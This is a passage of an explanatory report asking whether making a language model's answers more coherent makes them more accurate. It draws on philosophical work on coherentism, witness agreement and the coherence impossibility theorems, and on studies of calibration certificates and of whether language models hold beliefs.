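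If Qiu and colleagues had stopped each run at its best round, the average would have been 45.9%. Part of this difference is luck, since picking the best of many noisy results inflates the average, but stopping early can also prevent real declines in accuracy. The best round varied widely between runs, and finding it required the correct answers. Without those answers, a developer can see the model agreeing with itself more and more but can't tell when its accuracy starts to fall.

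## Does coherence make beliefs more likely to be true?

A developer who sees a model become more consistent might take this as evidence that it is also becoming more accurate. Philosophers have debated the same inference about people's beliefs for decades, and have worked out fairly precisely when it works.

### The coherence theory of justification

Suppose Lucy believes she will pass an exam because she prepared well. She then needs a reason to believe that she prepared well, and a reason for that reason, apparently without end. Foundationalists stop this regress at beliefs that need no further support, such as those that come directly from perception. Coherentists deny that justification has to be a chain of reasons. Laurence BonJour argued in 1985 that justification applies primarily to a whole system of beliefs, which is justified when its beliefs fit together well enough. A single belief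 is then justified by its place in the system.

BonJour thought coherent beliefs must have what philosophers often call mutual support, as well as obeying the rules of logic and probability. The claims "all ravens are black", "this bird is a raven" and "this bird is black" support one another, while "this chair is brown", "electrons are negatively charged" and "today is Thursday" are unrelated. Both sets are consistent, so a coherence regulariser would penalise neither, but BonJour counted only the first as properly coherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* lists his criteria, which include consistency, the number and strength of the inferences that connect the beliefs, and the absence of unexplained anomalies.

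The theory faces two classic objections. The first is that every coherent system has equally coherent rivals that contradict it. In the smallest example from the start of this report, full confidence in A and full confidence in its negation both had a penalty of zero. The second is that a system can be coherent but have no connection to the world, like the plot of a careful novel. Coherence is a relation among beliefs, so it's unclear why it should be evidence about anything outside them.

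Most coherentists respond by giving a special role to beliefs that are close to experience. BonJour used beliefs that arise spontaneously, without inference. This brings the theory close to weak foundationalism, the view that coherence can strengthen beliefs that already have some support but can't justify beliefs from nothing. In training, an anchor made of known answers plays a similar role. An anchor that only keeps a model close to an earlier version doesn't, because it favours the model's old beliefs whether or not they are true.

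### Witnesses who agree

In 1946, the philosopher C. I. Lewis defended weak foundationalism with the example of unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report might be weak evidence, but their agreement would be a remarkable coincidence if the story were false. BonJour went further and claimed that the witnesses need no initial credibility.

Probability theory favours Lewis. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each of two sources is right with probability r, whichever is the case. If the sources are independent and both say the claim is true, the probability that they are right is

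r² / (r² + (1 − r)²)

With r at 0.7, this is 0.49/0.58, or about 84%. The table gives other cases.

| Each source is right | Two independent sources agree | Five independent sources agree | The others copy the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84% | 99% | 70% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 31% | 12% | 40% |

When two independent sources agree on a claim, it is more likely to be true than if only one had reported it, provided that each source is reliable. If their reports have no connection to the truth, agreement makes no difference, and if the sources tend to be wrong, agreement makes the claim even less likely to be true. If one source copies the other, the second report adds no evidence.

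The philosopher Erik Olsson proved the general point in 2002. If independent reports don't individually change the probability of a claim, their agreement doesn't change it either. Reports are independent here if, once we know whether the claim is true, learning one doesn't help us predict the others. A report that doesn't change the claim's probability must be equally likely whether the claim is true or false. Because the reports are independent, the same holds for any number of them together.

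Some philosophers have tried to save BonJour's claim by changing what "no credibility" means. Roche suggests that BonJour required only that a single report leave the reported statement 50% likely to be true. If the statement started at 10%, two such independent reports would raise it to 90%. But then each report is strong evidence by itself, since it alone raises the probability from 10% to 50%.

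Agreement is stronger evidence of truth in Lewis's example than on a yes/no question, because the witnesses could have told many different false stories. Suppose a question has 100 possible answers, and each source is right only 10% of the time, with its mistakes spread evenly over the other 99. When two independent sources give the same answer, they are right about 55% of the time. If each source instead gives the same popular misconception 45% of the time, two sources that agree have usually both repeated the misconception, and they are right only about 5% of the time.

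### A network as its own witness

A network's answers provide little independent evidence for one another because they come from the same weights, trained on the same data. A model that has absorbed a false claim will probably repeat it under many wordings. Sampling several answers at random doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on half of all yes/no questions and 45% of the time on the rest, and we sample two answers to each. Its overall accuracy is 70%. When the two answers agree, they are right about 78% of the time, compared with 84% if the mistakes were independent. On the harder half, answers that agree are right only 40% of the time, which is worse than the 45% for a single answer. The mistakes are correlated even though each answer is drawn independently, because both answers depend on which half the question comes from.

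Some pairs of answers are closer to independent than others. Two answers sampled from the same prompt share nearly everything. Elhady and colleagues take a vote among answers in different languages, which share less, as do the two views of a web page in Blum and Mitchell's co-training.

Training for agreement can also make agreement less useful as evidence of accuracy. Suppose a model answers two wordings of a yes/no question independently, each with 70% accuracy. The answers agree on 58% of questions, and when they agree, they are right 84% of the time. If the model is then trained so that its second answer always copies its first, the answers agree on every question, but accuracy is still 70% and agreement no longer helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Paleka and colleagues found a correlation between consistency and accuracy in models they had not trained on their checks. Such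 a correlation may disappear once developers use the same checks as a penalty. Checks that the penalty doesn't cover should be more informative, provided that the effects of training haven't spread to them.

### Adding a belief

Klein and Warfield argued in 1994 that coherence isn't a guide to truth even in a single person's beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates their argument with an example. Jane says that Tweety is a bird, and Carl says that Tweety can't fly. These claims fit together badly, since most birds fly. Then Rick says that Tweety is a penguin, which reconciles the first two claims and makes the set more coherent. But the three claims can't be more likely to all be true than the first two, and here they are less likely, because Tweety could have been an ostrich. So adding a belief can raise coherence while lowering the chance that every belief is true.

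Bovens and Olsson replied in 2002 that this comparison ignores the evidence that Rick's report provides. Suppose that out of every 100 animals Tweety might be, 49 are birds that fly, 49 are flightless animals that aren't birds, one is a penguin and one is an ostrich. Before anyone speaks, the chance that Tweety is a flightless bird is 2% and the chance that Tweety is a penguin is 1%. Suppose also that the sources are independent and that each is ten times as likely to make a claim if it is true as if it is false. After Jane and Carl have spoken, the chance that both are right is about 17%. After Rick has spoken too, the chance that all three are right is about 48%, so the larger set of claims is both more coherent and more likely to be true.

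This reply depends on Rick having some access to the facts. If Jane invented the penguin to reconcile her claim with Carl's, there would be no third report, and Klein and Warfield's original comparison would apply. A language model that writes its own explanation for two conflicting beliefs is in a similar position to Jane, unless the explanation draws on something it learned separately.

### The impossibility theorems

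One could still hope that greater coherence makes a set of reports more likely to be true when everything else is equal. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, proved that no measure based on the probabilities of the claims can guarantee this, even when the sources are independent and equally reliable. Let aᵢ be the prior probability that exactly i of the n claims are false. Let x be the probability that a source reports a claim if it is false, divided by the probability that it does so if it is true. Then

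P(all claims true, given the reports) = a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₙxⁿ)

The table applies this to two sets of three claims. Both sets have the same prior probability of being entirely true.

| | None false | One false | Two false | Three false | All true, x = 0.1 | All true, x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 5% | 30% | 10% | 55% | 61% | 17% |
| Second set | 5% | 20% | 70% | 5% | 65% | 15% |

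With reliable sources (x = 0.1), the second set is more likely to be true. The main alternative is then that one report is wrong, which was less likely to begin with in the second set. With less reliable sources (x = 0.5), two wrong reports become a serious possibility, and the first set is more likely to be true. Coherence is a property of the claims, so it doesn't depend on how reliable their sources are. Whichever set a measure ranks as more coherent will therefore be less likely to be true than the other at some level of reliability.

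The proof assumes that coherence is a property of whole sets of claims, that it depends only on the claims' probabilities, and that any two sets can be compared for coherence. Bovens and Hartmann think the last assumption is the weakest, so some pairs of sets may not be comparable. They also show that the problem does not arise when each set has two claims and the prior probability that both claims are true is the same for each set.

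Olsson's 2005 theorem needs only two independent witnesses who make the same claim. The witnesses may or may not be reliable, and their agreement changes how reliable they seem. Olsson holds the initial probability of reliability fixed but lets the prior probability of the claim vary. Any coherence measure that depends on that prior will then sometimes give the higher score to the case where the claim is less likely to be true.

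These theorems don't contradict the dominance theorem, which guarantees only that some coherent list of credences is more accurate than a given incoherent one. They are a bigger problem for methods that reward mutual support, such as Wen and colleagues' search for mutually predictable labels. Qiu and colleagues avoid the theorems by defining coherence as the joint probability that the pretrained model assigns to a list of answers. A more coherent list is then more likely to be true by the model's own estimate, but that estimate may be wrong, so the isolation objection still applies.

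### Coherence as a rule of thumb

One response is to accept the theorems and settle for a measure of coherence that is right in most cases rather than all. *Coherence as a heuristic* (Angere, 2008) defined degrees of truth-conduciveness and found in simulations that, for almost all the established measures, a more coherent set was also more probable in most cases. *Why Coherence Matters* (Hartmann and Trpin, 2023) proposed a measure that tracked the truth better than its rivals. It compares how much the claims overlap in probability with how much they would overlap if they were unrelated. Hartmann and Trpin argue that coherence is probably the best guide we have when more direct evidence is unavailable.

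Other philosophers disagree about which factors "everything else equal" should hold fixed. If enough are held fixed, more coherence will mean a higher probability of truth, but the Stanford Encyclopedia warns that the connection could then be true by definition.

Perhaps coherence is more useful as a warning of error. In 2011, the OPERA experiment reported neutrinos travelling faster than light. Physicists distrusted the result because it conflicted with relativity, and the cause turned out to be a faulty cable. But distrusting results that conflict with accepted ones can also preserve a mistake. Robert Millikan's 1913 value for the charge of the electron was slightly wrong, and for years scientists discounted better measurements because they disagreed with it. Trpin and Justin's *Coherence as a Constraint on Scientific Inquiry* uses these cases to motivate a simulation of when heeding such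 warnings helps.

Their simulated agents had to learn how likely four related events were: clouds, rain, a running sprinkler and wet grass. They knew which events influenced which, but not how strongly. In each of 50 rounds, they received a batch of 100 observations, some of them misleading. One kind of agent learned from every batch, while the other rejected a batch if learning from it would make its picture of the most probable situation less coherent.

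The table shows how much closer to the truth the second kind of agent's beliefs ended up, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Negative numbers mean that rejecting evidence made its beliefs less accurate.

| Misleading evidence | Accurate starting beliefs | Inaccurate starting beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors, 5% | 0.02 | −0.08 |
| Random errors, 30% | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| Biased source, 5% | −0.02 | −0.08 |
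| Biased source, 30% | 0.00 | −0.08 |

Rejecting incoherent evidence helped a lot when errors were frequent and random, but never when they came from a biased source. In one example with a biased source, the agent that rejected incoherent evidence moved away from the truth, while the agent that accepted everything moved towards it. Trpin and Justin attribute the benefit under random errors to conservatism, because the agent that rejected evidence mostly stayed near its starting beliefs. They compared only these two kinds of agent, so it isn't clear whether coherence picked out the bad batches of evidence or whether rejecting just as many at random would have worked too.

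The results resemble those for image classifiers, where agreement averaged out random label errors but tended to reinforce a network's own systematic errors. A language model's false beliefs probably come mostly from misconceptions that many writers share, so they are more like systematic errors than random ones.

### What incoherence can prove

Incoherence can at least prove that something is wrong. In *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, Kato (2026) worked out how much it proves about calibration when none of the right answers are known.

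Kato begins with two examples showing that coherence and calibration don't always go together. In the first, a model answers questions about a claim A and its negation. It gives A a probability of 0 in half of all cases and 1 in the other half, and it is always right. It always gives the negation a probability of 1/2, which is also calibrated because the negation is true half the time. Like the rain forecaster described earlier, this model is calibrated but incoherent, since its two answers never add up to 1. In the second example, a model's answers are always coherent but have nothing to do with the facts. No coherence check can detect this, so passing every check only means that nobody has shown the model to be miscalibrated.

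What incoherence proves also depends on the kind of calibration. Marginal calibration, the usual kind, compares a model's answer to one question, such as 70%, with how often the event happened across all the cases where the model gave that answer. Joint calibration is stricter because it groups cases only if they match on the answer to every related question. Kato shows the difference with an example in which four pairs of answers are equally common.

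| p(A) | p(not A) | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 5/4 |

The answers average 1/2 for each question, so the averages are coherent and cannot prove any calibration error. The average distance from the nearest coherent pair, measured as the average change needed per answer, is 3/16. This is the smallest joint calibration error the model could have. Its marginal error, which is the usual calibration error, could be as low as 1/16. Suppose A is true exactly when the model says 1. Its answers about A are then perfect, and so are its answers of 1/2 about the negation, as in the first counterexample. Only the answers 3/4 and 1/4 are wrong, each by 1/4. They make up a quarter of all answers, so the average error is 1/16. An auditor who reported a marginal error of 3/16 would be claiming three times what can be proved from the answers.

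We can see why the marginal error can't be lower by imagining a bettor who must choose her stake on each ticket from that ticket's price alone. She can profit from the last two rows, because she can identify each row by its price, 3/4 or 1/4. In the first two rows, she would need to buy the ticket on "not A" in one and sell it in the other, but its price is 1/2 in both, so she can't tell which to do. Kato proves that the smallest calibration error compatible with a model's answers equals the largest average profit a bettor can guarantee using only the information that the type of calibration allows. This holds at least when the model gives only finitely many different combinations of answers.

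A positive bound doesn't show which answer is wrong. If a model always gives both A and its negation a probability of 0.8, the average error is at least 0.3, but either answer could be perfectly calibrated, with all the error in the other.

The exact marginal bound is also unstable. In the first counterexample it is zero. If the answers of 1/2 change to 0.499 in one half of the cases and 0.501 in the other, it jumps to just over 1/4, because the bettor can now tell from the price which half they are in. Rounding the answers to two decimal places brings it back to zero. Kato therefore limits how quickly the bettor's stakes can change with the price. This gives a lower but stable bound, which is still positive whenever the exact one is.

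Kato then tested four models on two collections of texts with known topics. The models answered questions such as whether an article was about sport and whether it was not, and the method used these answers without the topic labels. The table gives the certificates, which are lower limits on the average marginal calibration error. A certificate of 0.029 means that the stated probabilities were off by at least 2.9 percentage points on average.

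| Model | AG News | DBpedia-14 |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.029 | – |
| Eikos-4B | 0.095 | 0.054 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.185 | 0.194 |
| DeBERTa | 0.070 | 0.032 |

All seven certificates were positive, and Kato had registered the analysis before collecting the data. Jev's pilot result on DBpedia-14 was zero, so Kato did not run the full test there. The certificates were between about half and nine tenths of the errors Kato estimated using labels. Each certificate is only a minimum for the error, so a model with a higher certificate isn't necessarily worse calibrated. The certificates also depend on the assumption that the listed topics cover every text, which Kato did not check.

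These results give another reason to be careful about training on coherence. In the first counterexample, moving each pair of answers to the nearest coherent pair changes (0, 1/2) to (1/4, 3/4) and (1, 1/2) to (3/4, 1/4). The total Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.125, as the dominance theorem guarantees. But the marginal calibration error rises from zero to 1/4, because A never happens when the model gives it probability 1/4 and always happens when the model gives it 3/4. Every certificate is now zero because the answers are coherent. Kato notes that this kind of correction can worsen marginal calibration while leaving nothing for a label-free test to find. A penalty that made the model fully coherent would also leave the test nothing to find, whatever it did to accuracy.

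### Should a language model be coherent at all?

So far we have treated a model's answers as beliefs that ought to fit together. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, doubt that this is true of every language model. They ask whether an incoherent model is irrational, like a person who believes both a claim and its negation, or merely arational, like a toaster, to which the norms of rationality don't apply.

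Hofweber and colleagues conclude that a purely pretrained model generally has no beliefs. They reason that a belief is defective if it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining something false. Pretraining adjusts a model's internal states to predict text, so even if those states represent the world, a false one that helps prediction isn't defective. Nor should the model be coherent, since the text it has to imitate is full of contradictions. Dragonevskiy's perfect predictor of two disagreeing authors would be incoherent but, on this view, not defective.

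Fine-tuning can change this. If developers reward a model for being truthful, its internal states acquire truth as a goal and can count as beliefs. Contradictory beliefs can't all be true, so the norms of logic then apply. The norms of probability apply as well, because a model that aims at accuracy has reason to avoid credences that some coherent list is certain to beat. To give a model credences at all, Hofweber and colleagues ask it whether a claim is true and compare the probability of all the ways of saying yes with that of all the ways of saying no:

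credence = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

This measures only what the model's answers reveal, so it wouldn't work for a model that can lie.

The distinction is hard to apply because people who rate answers reward what they believe to be true, which may not be the truth, as Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge. Their reasoning also suggests that a coherence penalty alone couldn't turn a pretrained model's internal states into beliefs, because it rewards agreement rather than truth. Developers can still have a reason to use the penalty without settling whether a model has beliefs, since people who ask a model for medical advice, for example, need its answers to be compatible.

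It is also hard to tell why a particular model is incoherent. A model fine-tuned for truthfulness still carries what it learned from contradictory text, so it could be contradicting itself because it is irrational or because it imitates that text well. To separate these explanations, the same researchers trained a new model on partly artificial text whose contradictions they could control. The model's probabilities seemed to track how incoherent the text was. The researchers take this largely as a sign that rational norms have some effect on the model, though a model that only imitated its data would probably show the same pattern.
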